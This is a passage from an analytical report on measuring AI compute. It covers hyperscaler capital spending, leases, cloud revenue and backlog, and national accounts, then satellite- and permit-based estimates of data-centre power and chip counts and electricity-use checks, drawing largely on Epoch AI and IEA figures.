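The plans add up to $720–740 billion, compared with about $725 billion after the first quarter's results. Even the figures for money already spent vary a little. Finance.ua gives $75.8 billion for Amazon, possibly because Amazon also publishes a figure that deducts incentives and proceeds from selling property.

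Oracle, the fifth hyperscaler, is harder to add to the four-company total because its fiscal quarters don't match calendar quarters. Epoch AI assigns each one to the calendar quarter it overlaps most. In late October, Oracle said it expected its capex to peak in this fiscal year and the next, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. The total also leaves out SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centres in Tennessee and plans to invest $88.1 billion this year, according to Finance.ua. SpaceX also builds rockets and satellites, so its total, like Amazon's, includes spending on things other than compute.

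### What the money buys

In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) call hyperscalers' capital spending one of the main proxies for AI infrastructure. They trust the trend more than the level, which includes a lot of spending unrelated to AI. Amazon is the clearest case, because it also builds warehouses and delivery centres. At the end of 2025, servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of the original cost of all its property and equipment.

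That third probably understates the share in current spending. The balance still includes warehouses that Amazon built many years ago, while servers wear out and are removed from it sooner. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says the $220 billion will go largely to AI data centres. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) notes that it also covers robots, semiconductors and satellites.

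Jassy also said that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds. At that rate it would install roughly 570,000 in a quarter. Dividing the latest quarter's capex by that number gives $136,000 per chip, about three times the $43,000 that Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's B300. The rest pays for servers, networks, buildings, warehouses and equipment that will start up later. Jassy did not specify which chips he meant, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how dividing capex by a chip price can overstate the number of chips installed.

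Microsoft publishes a more useful breakdown, which separates short-lived assets, mainly processors, from long-lived ones such as buildings. Short-lived assets made up about 75% of capex in the latest quarter, up from about two thirds in the previous three quarters and half in the same quarter of 2025, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Over that year, Microsoft's total quarterly capex rose by 30%, from $34.9 billion to $45.2 billion, while its spending on short-lived assets almost doubled, from about $17 billion to $34 billion.

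Not all of that $34 billion buys additional AI capacity. The category includes ordinary processors (CPUs), and in 2025 it also included replacements for worn-out servers and networking equipment (Directions on Microsoft, 2025). Higher memory and storage costs also accounted for some of the increase, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026). Still, the headline figure alone does not show most of the acceleration in Microsoft's equipment purchases.

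### Leases, partners and payment dates

Companies can lease data centres instead of buying them. Accounting rules treat some long leases, called finance leases, much like purchases financed with a loan. Other leases, called operating leases, count as rent. Microsoft includes new finance leases in its capex, but pays little cash when it signs them. Epoch AI therefore excludes them when it compares spending with cash income, though it earlier used a broader measure that included them. The broader measure is the better guide to capacity, but it still excludes operating leases.

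The usual four-company total mixes the two approaches. Microsoft's $45.2 billion includes finance leases, while Alphabet's $51.4 billion consists of cash purchases of property and equipment. Soto and colleagues warn that headline capex could increasingly understate investment in AI infrastructure as companies lease more of their capacity. FactSet (2026) finds that all five hyperscalers are turning more to outside finance, including large leases.

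Partners can also own the data centres a company uses. Meta secured $29 billion for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana through a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl, according to *AI datacenters now demand 5 gigawatt power*. If such a venture owns the buildings and rents them to Meta under an operating lease, Meta records their cost as rent over many years. Meta may still buy the chips itself, in which case its capex would include the chips but not the buildings.

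Payment timing shifts spending between quarters, because buyers may pay a deposit before chips arrive or pay on credit after delivery. In the latest quarter, Microsoft's cash payments for property and equipment grew faster than its total capex. The company attributed this to the gap between delivery and payment and to a smaller share of finance leases. Total capex was about $5 billion below Microsoft's forecast because outside suppliers delivered some data-centre capacity late. Microsoft then cut its planned capex for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion but said its underlying plans had not changed, so the cut doesn't necessarily show weaker demand for compute.

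### From dollars to gigawatts

To turn capex into capacity, an analyst needs the cost of a complete data centre. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which is the electrical power available to the computing equipment. Servers and networks account for $26 billion of it, and the building, land and utility connections for $12 billion. The conversion is then:

gigawatts of IT power = capex × share going to AI data centres ÷ $38 billion

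Epoch AI has also published a detailed cost model of a one-gigawatt site filled with Nvidia's NVL72 racks. Server and network costs come from public SemiAnalysis estimates, and building costs come from a construction-cost index for large US markets. Epoch AI assumes that all the power comes from the grid, and a site with its own gas turbines would probably cost more.

Epoch AI's earlier estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt was higher almost entirely because it counted only the power of the servers. Epoch AI assumes that total IT power is 1.14 times server power, which converts the earlier estimate to $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power. The lower current figure is therefore little evidence that data centres have become cheaper. The cost per gigawatt of total facility power, which includes cooling, is about $30 billion. An analyst who divides spending by one of these costs and reports the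 result under another definition of power can be wrong by a quarter or more.

The construction part has some outside support. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that building a 400-megawatt data centre costs about $4 billion in the United States and $2.4 billion in China. The US figure works out to $10 billion per gigawatt, close to Epoch AI's $12 billion, which also covers land. The larger part, servers and networks, depends on the same uncertain prices as the chip counts.

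The midpoint of the four companies' spending plans for 2026 is $730 billion. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) gives an outside estimate of the AI share, roughly 75% for the four companies and Oracle. The table uses that figure and a range of 50 to 90%, and shows what happens if servers and networks cost 20% less or more than Epoch AI assumes.

| AI share of capex | AI spending | GW if servers cost 20% less | GW at $38 billion each | GW if servers cost 20% more |
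|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $365 billion | 11.1 | 9.6 | 8.4 |
| 75% | $548 billion | 16.7 | 14.4 | 12.7 |
| 90% | $657 billion | 20.0 | 17.3 | 15.2 |

At Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, the estimate ranges from about 10 to 17 gigawatts. It depends much more on the assumed share of spending than on the uncertainty in the spending plans. Raising the share from 50% to 90% adds nearly 8 gigawatts, while raising spending from $720 billion to $740 billion at a 75% share adds only 0.4 gigawatts.

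The formula also assumes that companies buy buildings and servers in fixed proportions in the same year. In Epoch AI's model, servers and networks make up 68% of the cost. Microsoft was well below that proportion in the third quarter of 2025 and above it a year later, which suggests that it built or leased space ahead of need and then filled it. Dividing its total capex by $38 billion per gigawatt gives 0.9 gigawatts for the earlier quarter and 1.2 for the later one, an increase of 30%. Dividing only its spending on short-lived equipment by $26 billion per gigawatt gives 0.7 and 1.3, an increase of over 90%. Both calculations wrongly treat all of the money as AI spending. Equipment spending, where a company publishes it, is the better guide to capacity that will soon be running.

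### When prices rise

The companies' spending plans have grown by roughly 14% during the year, from at least $640 billion in January to about $730 billion in October. Higher prices could produce this increase without any additional compute. In Epoch AI's model, a rise of about 21% in the cost of servers and networks would raise the cost of a gigawatt by 14%, so the extra money would buy no extra capacity.

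Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the increase is due to prices, but memory has become more expensive. Microsoft mentioned memory prices when explaining its capex, and higher memory and storage costs also raised the price of personal computers. Soto and colleagues suggest using Korean export prices for memory as a public indicator, because Samsung and SK Hynix supply about 70% of the world's DRAM, the memory used in both PCs and AI chips. These indexes cover memory in general, so prices in long-term contracts for high-bandwidth memory may move differently.

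Epoch AI applies the same cost per watt to hardware of any age because it finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat over time. This works reasonably well across several chip generations but can miss a sudden rise in memory prices. The resulting estimate in gigawatts also does not reflect improvements in chip speed. Newer chips do more operations per watt and per dollar, so equal spending in two different years can add the same electrical capacity but very different amounts of compute.

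### Cloud revenue

Cloud companies rent out computers and software, and their revenue shows what customers pay for them. For capacity that a company rents out by the hour, we can write:

revenue = chips × hours × share of hours rented × price per hour

Suppose that a company owns 100,000 H100s, rents them out 60% of the time and charges $2 an hour. It earns about $1.05 billion a year. If it manages to rent them out 80% of the time at $2.25, it earns $1.58 billion, 50% more, without installing a single chip. (The numbers are invented, but price and occupancy do change.)

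Actual cloud revenue also includes many products other than AI chips. Amazon (2026) reported sales of $46.0 billion for its cloud division, AWS, in the third quarter of 2026, up 39%, but that includes storage, databases and ordinary servers. Microsoft Cloud brought in $63.9 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 3% After-Hours As AI Demand Powers Q1 Cloud Revenue*, but only $33.2 billion of it came from Azure, the business that rents out computing capacity. Office software accounts for much of the rest. ChannelNews' *Microsoft : Azure bondit de 48 %* gives $27.8 billion for all Microsoft 365 cloud products, including those for consumers. Microsoft published Azure's quarterly revenue in dollars for the first time with these results. Before that, it gave a growth rate each quarter, although in July 2025 it also said that Azure's annual revenue had passed $75 billion.

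Software revenue can grow because prices or billing rules change. Microsoft is moving some of its AI products from a fixed fee per employee towards charges based on use, and Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reports that the number of Copilot customers paying this way rose by more than 75% in one quarter. Amazon says Bedrock, its service for running AI models, processed nearly 17 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) as a year earlier. But smaller models and better software can process far more tokens on the same chip, so usage figures can't replace a count of chips.

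Fuller use of existing chips probably adds little to cloud revenue growth at present. Jassy said that customers take up AWS capacity almost as fast as Amazon installs it, which leaves few idle chips to rent out. If so, most of the growth has to come from new equipment, higher prices or software. Cloud revenue also excludes compute that companies use themselves. Meta earns its money mainly from advertising, and Google uses many of its TPUs for its own products, so much of their compute produces no cloud revenue.

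### Backlog and rental prices

Backlog, which accountants call remaining performance obligation, is contracted revenue that a company has not yet earned. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1* lists a commercial backlog of $259 billion for September 2024. By September 2026 the backlog had reached $677 billion, 2.6 times as much. Microsoft's quarterly cloud revenue grew more slowly over the same period, from $38.9 billion to $63.9 billion, or 1.6 times as much.

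A fast-growing backlog is evidence of demand and can help explain why a company is building. It is poor evidence of existing capacity, because a contract enters the backlog when it is signed, even if the provider has yet to build the data centre. The backlog also includes more than AI chips. CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* reports that Microsoft told analysts in October 2025 that its backlog covered "numerous products". The size of a backlog also depends on the length of its contracts, which Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* of the same call puts at two years on average, weighted by value. A customer that extends a $10 billion-a-year contract from two years to five adds $30 billion to the backlog but needs no more chips in any one year.

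The rental price of a GPU, usually quoted per hour, measures how scarce a certain type of chip is on the open market. A rising price shows that demand has grown faster than supply, but supply may also have grown a great deal, so the price alone can't be used to determine the number of chips. Advertised prices also differ from those in large private contracts. Token prices have the same problem, which is partly why Soto and colleagues publish no series for them. Rental prices are most useful when a customer's bill is known, because an analyst can then estimate how many chips that customer rents.

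Costs also link revenue to capacity. In Epoch AI's model, a gigawatt of AI capacity costs its owner about $8.5 billion a year, including a return on the invested capital. AI rental revenue of $10 billion a year would pay for 1.2 gigawatts if the owner just covered its costs, or 0.6 gigawatts if it charged twice its costs. The yearly cost per gigawatt rises to about $13 billion if servers are assumed to last three years, and falls to $7 billion if they are assumed to last seven.

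### The national accounts

Official statistics record investment by all companies in a country, including landlords, start-ups and other firms that the hyperscaler totals omit, but they don't report AI investment separately. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts US investment in computing infrastructure, including ordinary computers, at 1.4% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, puts the total for that quarter slightly higher, at about 1.5%, and attributes investment worth about 0.8% of GDP to AI.

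Epoch AI builds the AI part from three sources. It takes data-centre construction from the Census Bureau. For servers, it uses the Bureau of Economic Analysis's figures for computers and related equipment, extends the 2015–2022 trend to the present, and attributes everything above the trend to AI. It estimates networking equipment from company revenue and market research, because the official category that includes it is mostly ordinary telecoms. As a check, it finds that computer investment since mid-2023 has moved closely with US imports of GPUs and Nvidia's sales to US customers.

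The extended trend is the weakest part of the method. If companies now buy fewer office computers to save money for AI, the method understates AI investment, and if they are replacing old office computers faster than before, it overstates it. Soto and colleagues expect such estimates to become less reliable the further they get from 2022. They also note that the United States imports much of the equipment, so the investment's share of GDP overstates what the boom adds to domestic production. This doesn't affect an estimate of compute, which includes imported and domestic servers alike.

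These figures allow a rough check on the undisclosed AI share of capex. US GDP is a little over $31 trillion a year, so the AI investment in the national accounts, at 0.8% of GDP, is about $250 billion. Fitzgerald's totals imply that the four companies spent around $130 billion in the first quarter, or $530 billion at a yearly rate. Epoch AI assumes that about 70% of hyperscaler capex goes to the United States, which would be $370 billion. If the four companies made all the AI investment in the national accounts, AI would be about two thirds of their US capex. Other companies made some of it, which lowers the share, while leased buildings and different payment dates could move it in either direction. The result falls within the 50 to 90% range but is too rough to narrow it much.

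### Counting the same money twice

Totals for funding, backlog, capex and chip sales often count the same money at different stages. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, and the developer signs a $10 billion contract with a cloud company. The cloud company then builds an $8 billion data centre and spends $5 billion of that on the chip maker's products. Headlines could report $10 billion of funding, $10 billion of backlog, $8 billion of capex and $5 billion of chip sales. These add up to $33 billion, but the only new asset is one data centre worth $8 billion.

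Some suppliers finance their customers. Meta has announced plans to issue $95 billion of securities with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Finance.ua. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, which rents AWS capacity. Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of other income for the second quarter of 2026, mostly from that investment, compared with AWS operating profit of $16.6 billion. Amazon lists such gains separately from sales, but its net income includes them, so anyone using net income to judge cloud demand would mistake the rising value of Amazon's stake in a customer for payments from customers.

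Leases can also cause double counting. If a property company builds a data centre and Microsoft signs a finance lease for it, the building can appear in the capex of both. The cloud companies also buy from one another and from their suppliers' other customers. Amazon's list of new AWS agreements in the third quarter includes Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Oracle. If one of these companies resells capacity it rents from AWS, it and Amazon both report revenue from the same chips.

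Chips bought with supplier finance are real, and each sale counts once in Nvidia's revenue no matter who financed it. Supplier finance matters more for forecasts, because an order that depends on the seller's money is weaker evidence of lasting demand than one the buyer pays for from its own income.

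## How can satellite images and permits reveal a data centre's capacity?

Analysts estimate a single data centre's computing capacity from the equipment outside its buildings, because company accounts give only one spending total for all of a company's data centres. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and most large AI data centres need rows of outdoor fans to remove it. An analyst who identifies and counts those fans can estimate how much power the computing equipment can use, and from that how many chips the site could hold.

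### One site from discovery to estimate

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which the developer Crusoe is building for OpenAI, is one of the best-documented sites. *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, by Cleanview, a company that tracks energy and data-centre projects, found that Crusoe applied for a permit to build a 360-megawatt gas power plant there five months before the public announcement of Stargate. The approval came six days later. Anyone reading Texas permits at the time could have known that a very large electricity user was coming, though not necessarily who it was.

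Epoch AI already had Abilene in an older database of GPU clusters. It finds other sites through news reports, company announcements, social media and other trackers, and sometimes by accident. While looking for Meta's Prometheus data centre in New Albany, Ohio, its researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park.

News reports often give only the town or county of a data centre, so analysts search there for large areas of freshly cleared land, often in free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites. Each pixel is about ten metres across, which is too coarse to show a cooling fan but good enough to show roughly when clearing began and when roofs went on. In Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI found large new buildings on cleared land and recognised them as Amazon's because they looked like a site it had already identified in Indiana.

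The next step needs commercial images with pixels of about 30 to 50 centimetres. These show three kinds of equipment that, in combination, distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory:

- Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, on the roof or around the building.
- Backup generators, which usually burn diesel, are smaller boxes without fans, in rows along the walls.
- A substation, which connects the site to the grid, usually looks like a grey slab with transformers and cables on it. In China and the United Arab Emirates it may be inside a building.

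At Abilene, the images show rows of boxes with 24 fans each. Epoch AI identified the boxes as air-cooled chillers, refrigeration units that release heat by blowing outside air over coils. Substations and gas turbines stand at the edge of the campus.

Permits add details that satellite images can't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so US data centres normally need an air-quality permit, which lists the number and power of the planned generators. Many owners install enough to run the whole site during a power cut, and in that case the generators' combined output indicates the site's peak power. But Epoch AI finds that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI sites. Permit files may also contain blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. For Abilene, Crusoe itself published power and GPU figures in its 2024 impact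 report.

### From cooling to power, and from power to chips

Epoch AI estimates how much heat each cooling unit can remove from the number and diameter of its fans and its floor area. It derived the relationship from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Two formulas then give the site's power:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

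The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system must also remove. Peak PUE is the power the whole facility can draw divided by IT power. It describes capacity, whereas ordinary PUE describes energy use over time. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence.

A third formula converts IT power into chips:

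number of chips = IT power ÷ (rated power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside the AI servers. IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside those servers. For Nvidia's NVL72 rack, multiplying the two overheads gives 1.74.

Suppose an image shows 60 chillers that can each remove 2 megawatts of heat, or 120 megawatts in total. If the cooling overhead is 1.2, the IT power is 100 megawatts, and at a peak PUE of 1.4 the whole facility could draw 140 megawatts. The table shows how many chips would fit. For the H100, it uses a combined overhead of 2.03, which *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) took from the specifications of an Nvidia server.

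| Chip | Rated power | Power with overheads | Chips in 100 MW | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 700 W | 1,421 W | 70,400 | 70,400 H100e |
| Nvidia Blackwell in an NVL72 rack | 1,200 W | 2,088 W | 47,900 | 121,000 H100e |

The same building, with the same fans outside, has 72% more computing capacity if it contains the newer chips. Published figures for real sites also differ in computing capacity per megawatt. Epoch AI lists Abilene at 824 megawatts of IT power and 1,019,000 H100e, or about 124,000 H100e per 100 megawatts, which is close to the Blackwell row. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana (Project Rainier) has more power, at 1,037 megawatts, but only 818,000 H100e, or 79,000 per 100 megawatts, because Amazon uses its own Trainium chips there. The difference is larger for Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's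 compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the site has up to 30% of the IT power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 but only about 7% of its computing capacity.

The chip type matters a great deal, but inferring it from the owner's recent purchases could be circular. Epoch AI bases its count of xAI's chips on its analysis of xAI's data centres, and its count of Amazon's chips relies partly on the same kind of analysis. It therefore infers what a building contains using only the ownership data that doesn't rely on its data-centre analysis.

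The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests that foundations visible in images taken before the roof goes on could show how many rows of racks the owner plans to install. That would help to check the cooling estimate, but only for sites photographed at that stage of construction.

When the number of chips is public, analysts can run the calculation in reverse. Pilz and colleagues estimate that xAI's first Colossus site, with 200,000 chips, needs 312 megawatts:

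200,000 chips × 700 W × 2.03 × 1.10 = 312 MW

The last factor is the power usage effectiveness (PUE) assumed for 2025. The local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, said xAI had requested 300 megawatts. Estimates based on the cooling equipment at the same site ranged much more widely, from 200 to 500 megawatts, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A chip count therefore gives a better power estimate than a count of cooling fans, but owners seldom publish chip counts.

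### How accurate are the estimates?

Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, provides the cleanest test of the cooling model. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and used its model to estimate their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which is equivalent to 211.7 megawatts under the industry's standard conversion. The two figures differ by less than 1%.

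This confirms that the model can estimate a cooling tower's capacity correctly, but it does not test the later steps from cooling to IT power and chips. Epoch AI obtained a true cooling capacity for only one other site. Elsewhere it compared the model's results with less direct figures, such as IT power estimated from the number of chips, and the results were between 77% and 118% of those figures. That range makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data after finding larger errors.

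In principle the errors could be bigger. Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity can be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how the owner runs it, and a satellite image does not show how fast a fan is turning. Epoch AI says that 80% of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that means an 80% chance that the true value is between 71 and 140 megawatts. The range was slightly wider for the early version of the database. PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI*, a Polish technology report on that version, gives the 80% range as 66 to 150% of the estimate.

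The factor of 1.4 applies to power. If the site in the example contained Blackwell chips, its capacity would be between about 86,000 and 169,000 H100e. If the analyst also assumed the wrong chip generation, the error could be much larger.

Using several sources narrows the range. Epoch AI had six for Abilene, including direct reports of power capacity and its own cooling and chip models. The six estimates of each building's total power ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI chose 147 as the most trustworthy and consistent. At that figure, the eight buildings would need about 1.18 gigawatts, while the highest estimate would give 1.52 gigawatts. The gas plant in Crusoe's first permit could have supplied less than a third of the 1.18 gigawatts, so relying on that permit alone would have badly underestimated the site.

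Misidentifying the type of cooling equipment is a more serious error than miscounting fans. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water, and its model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI noticed the mistake because this was unrealistic for a building of that size. A similar mistake that led to a believable estimate would be harder to notice.

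Other trackers provide only a loose check, because they don't all measure the same thing. Cleanview's *New Look, New Tools* puts Colossus 2 at 1.8 gigawatts of "active power", while Epoch AI gives it 946 megawatts of IT power. Adding cooling and other overheads, at a peak PUE of 1.4, raises Epoch AI's figure to 1.3 gigawatts, which closes less than half of the gap. Cleanview may be counting power supply that the chips do not yet use, or one of the estimates may be wrong.

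Estimates for all large sites combined look more alike. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, the International Energy Agency uses satellite images to track 93 large "AI factories" and puts their capacity at 17 gigawatts. Epoch AI's 96 sites had 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and 19.6 gigawatts of facility power in late November 2026. The agency's figure falls between Epoch's two, but this is weak evidence that the totals are right unless the agency compiled its list independently and we know which kind of power it counted.

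### Announced, permitted, built and operating capacity

A headline about a "one-gigawatt data centre" can refer to the capacity a company plans to build, has permission to build, has built, or is running. These figures can differ because construction can take years and some announced capacity will never be built.

Announcements are the weakest evidence. The planned Stratos data centre in Utah would use 9 gigawatts if completed, but opposition and lawsuits have delayed its start, according to Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*. Its backers expect to use only 1.5 gigawatts at first. In *2026 Trends in Data Center Services & Infrastructure*, S&P Global also expects that some current plans may be late or never happen.

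Requests for grid connections can grow even faster than announcements. OKDIARIO's *Centros de datos bendecidos desde el espacio*, citing figures from the regulator Ofgem, reports that contracted demand in Britain's connection queue rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts between November 2024 and June 2025, mainly because of data-centre projects. A project can join the queue long before construction starts, so the tripling is weak evidence of how many chips British data centres contained.

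Satellite images are particularly useful for checking announcements about construction. The Federation of American Scientists compared images of a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with press releases from its developer, Khazna. In October 2024 Khazna said that work had begun, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows disturbed ground and the outline of the site. On 21 April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows that the building's foundations were unfinished, and part of them was still bare in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but the schedule also slipped, from a start in the third quarter of 2025 to completion of an "initial project phase" in December 2026.

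Permits set out what an owner is allowed to build, which can be more or less than what it actually builds. The Federation of American Scientists reports that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at the first Colossus site, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received permission for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October shows 12 turbines.

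Permits for one site can also be spread across several authorities. Jacobs notes in *A new map reveals the true scale* that xAI put the gas turbines for Colossus 2 across the state border in Mississippi, so a search of Tennessee's permits alone would miss them.

It is harder to tell from above whether a finished building is operating. Cooling units suggest that the owner is close to using it, but the racks inside could still be empty. Thermal images from drones can help, and satellites may soon provide them too. The Federation of American Scientists points to HotSat-2, a commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026, whose resolution of up to 3.5 metres would probably be enough to show useful heat patterns from buildings. Even a running site rarely uses all the power it could. Epoch AI puts typical average consumption at 60 to 80% of capacity.

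Even forecasts based on construction progress can be too early. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected five US sites to pass one gigawatt of facility power by July 2026. A year after that forecast, New Carlisle and Colossus 2 were clearly above one gigawatt, and Abilene probably was. Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, Georgia, which Epoch AI had called a borderline case for March, had 636 megawatts of IT power, which is less than a gigawatt of facility power even if overheads add 50%. Meta's Prometheus, due in May, was not among the five largest sites by IT power, the smallest of which had 473 megawatts, so Prometheus also missed its date unless Epoch AI has since divided it into several entries.

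Users of the database need to keep these stages apart, because it includes unfinished sites. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you*, a map based on Epoch AI's data, shows 76 of the 96 sites as operating and 20 as under construction. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that one unfinished site will reach 5.1 million H100e in late 2028, 4.6 times the present capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI adds a planned site only once construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely, so its projections are more reliable than a list of announcements, though still uncertain.

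### How much of the world's compute do the databases cover?

Pilz and colleagues built an earlier dataset from text instead of images. They ran automated Google searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", used a language model to extract names and chip counts from more than 20,000 web pages, and checked the candidates by hand. They also used the TOP500 ranking and other lists. The dataset covers about 500 AI supercomputers that started operating between 2019 and early 2025, which they estimate held 10 to 20% of the world's capacity.

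The dataset's gaps result from what companies choose to publish. It contained between 20 and 37% of all H100s Nvidia had made, but less than 4% of Google's TPUs. It covered 43% of Meta's H100s and none of Apple's. Nvidia and its customers have reasons to advertise a large new cluster, whereas Google gains little from describing chips that only it uses. Because of this uneven coverage, Pilz and colleagues do not analyse how compute is distributed across companies or chip types.

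Epoch AI's database of data centres, which began in November 2025, depends less on what owners say about their chips. Its coverage has grown quickly:

| Date | Sites | Estimated share of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2025 | 13 | about 15% |
| 16 September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| 3 December 2026 | over 90 | 46% (90% interval 30–79%) |

The first figure in the table is a share of the chips that designers had delivered, while the last is a share of the chips already deployed. If chips take one quarter to install, 15% of delivered capacity would be about 19% of deployed capacity, so coverage grew a little less than it appears to in the table. Adding about ten sites in the autumn of 2026 raised the share by only two percentage points, partly because the world total was also growing.

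The interval matters more than the central figure for anyone scaling the database up to a world total. The world has 1.3 times as much compute as the database if coverage is 79%, but 3.3 times as much if it is 30%. Writing in the press, Jacobs gives the early figure of 15% as the share of AI compute in hidden facilities, when it was the share that Epoch AI had found.

Much of the remainder is probably in sites too small or too ordinary to attract attention. Epoch AI warns that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute. The industry has far more sites than any of these databases lists. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) reports 831 sites with construction under way at the end of September 2025, with a combined capacity of over 23 gigawatts, though not all of them are for AI. Epoch AI also limits its database mostly to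 sites that started operating in 2024 or later, so it leaves out older buildings that may since have received AI chips.

Other sites are visible but hard to measure. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, out of satellites' view. Epoch AI expects designs without visible cooling to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space. Cloudy regions yield fewer usable images, and a recent high-resolution image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars, which limits how often outsiders can check a site.

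Analysts disagree about how much this evidence can show. In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. The Federation of American Scientists replies in a report that images can still verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. The report was written by someone who had worked on Epoch AI's database, so it is not a fully independent assessment of that database. The results partly support both sides. Counting fans has produced useful power estimates, but analysts nearly always need other evidence to identify the type of chip. Images are also much better for examining known sites than for finding new ones, because many data centres look like other large industrial buildings from above.

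That favours places where companies and local authorities publish a lot. The database contains more sites in the United States than in any other country, including 14 in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia. Few other countries put as many permits online. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites in the September version were in China, and attributes this to the limits of open sources, not to where companies are building. Epoch AI is trying to correct the imbalance by accepting smaller sites abroad than in the United States. This makes the map more complete, but each country's total then reflects Epoch AI's selection rules as well as the real distribution of data centres.

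## Do electricity figures agree with the chip counts?

Electricity use can serve as a check on chip counts because every running chip draws electricity. The main official estimates of electricity use agree with the chip counts to within a factor of about two, but this is weak evidence because they also start from the number of chips and servers that manufacturers have shipped. Meter readings are more independent, but the available ones cover whole data centres and do not separate AI from other work.

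### From servers to terawatt-hours

The main estimate for the United States comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), a government-funded research centre. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, add each year's server shipments to the existing stock and remove servers after a fixed life, which is five years for those with AI chips. Two formulas then give the electricity use:

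average power = working power × share of time working + idle power × share of time idle

electricity = number of servers × average power × 8,760 hours × PUE

They assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power, a figure from measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory. They also assume that training servers work 80% of the time. Inference servers are assumed to work much less, reaching only 20% by 2030, because companies install enough of them to handle the busiest hours.

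At those rates, a server rated at 10 kilowatts would average 8.4 kilowatts in training and 3.6 in inference, even if it drew all 10 while working. The inference server would use about 32 megawatt-hours a year, or 36 with a PUE of 1.145, the average that Smith and colleagues calculate for US sites serving AI equipment in 2024. Across all types of equipment, they estimate that US data centres used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh) that year, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. One terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours.

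The International Energy Agency (IEA) does a similar calculation for the whole world. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026) estimates that data centres had 82 gigawatts of computing equipment in 2025, or 114 gigawatts with cooling and other equipment. On average, they used just under half of the 114 gigawatts, or 485 TWh over the year.

Berkeley Lab separates AI from other computing by server type, counting servers with two, four or eight GPUs, servers with custom chips such as TPUs, and some servers that run AI on ordinary processors. The IEA also models servers with AI chips separately, but its most prominent AI figures are for "AI-focused" data centres, which have large numbers of these servers. Those figures can include ordinary servers and storage at the same sites, and they leave out AI chips elsewhere.

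The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that electricity use at AI-focused sites grew 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centres. Spencer and Singh expect use at these sites to more than triple by 2030, to about 465 TWh, which implies that they used less than 155 TWh in 2025.

### Shared shipment data

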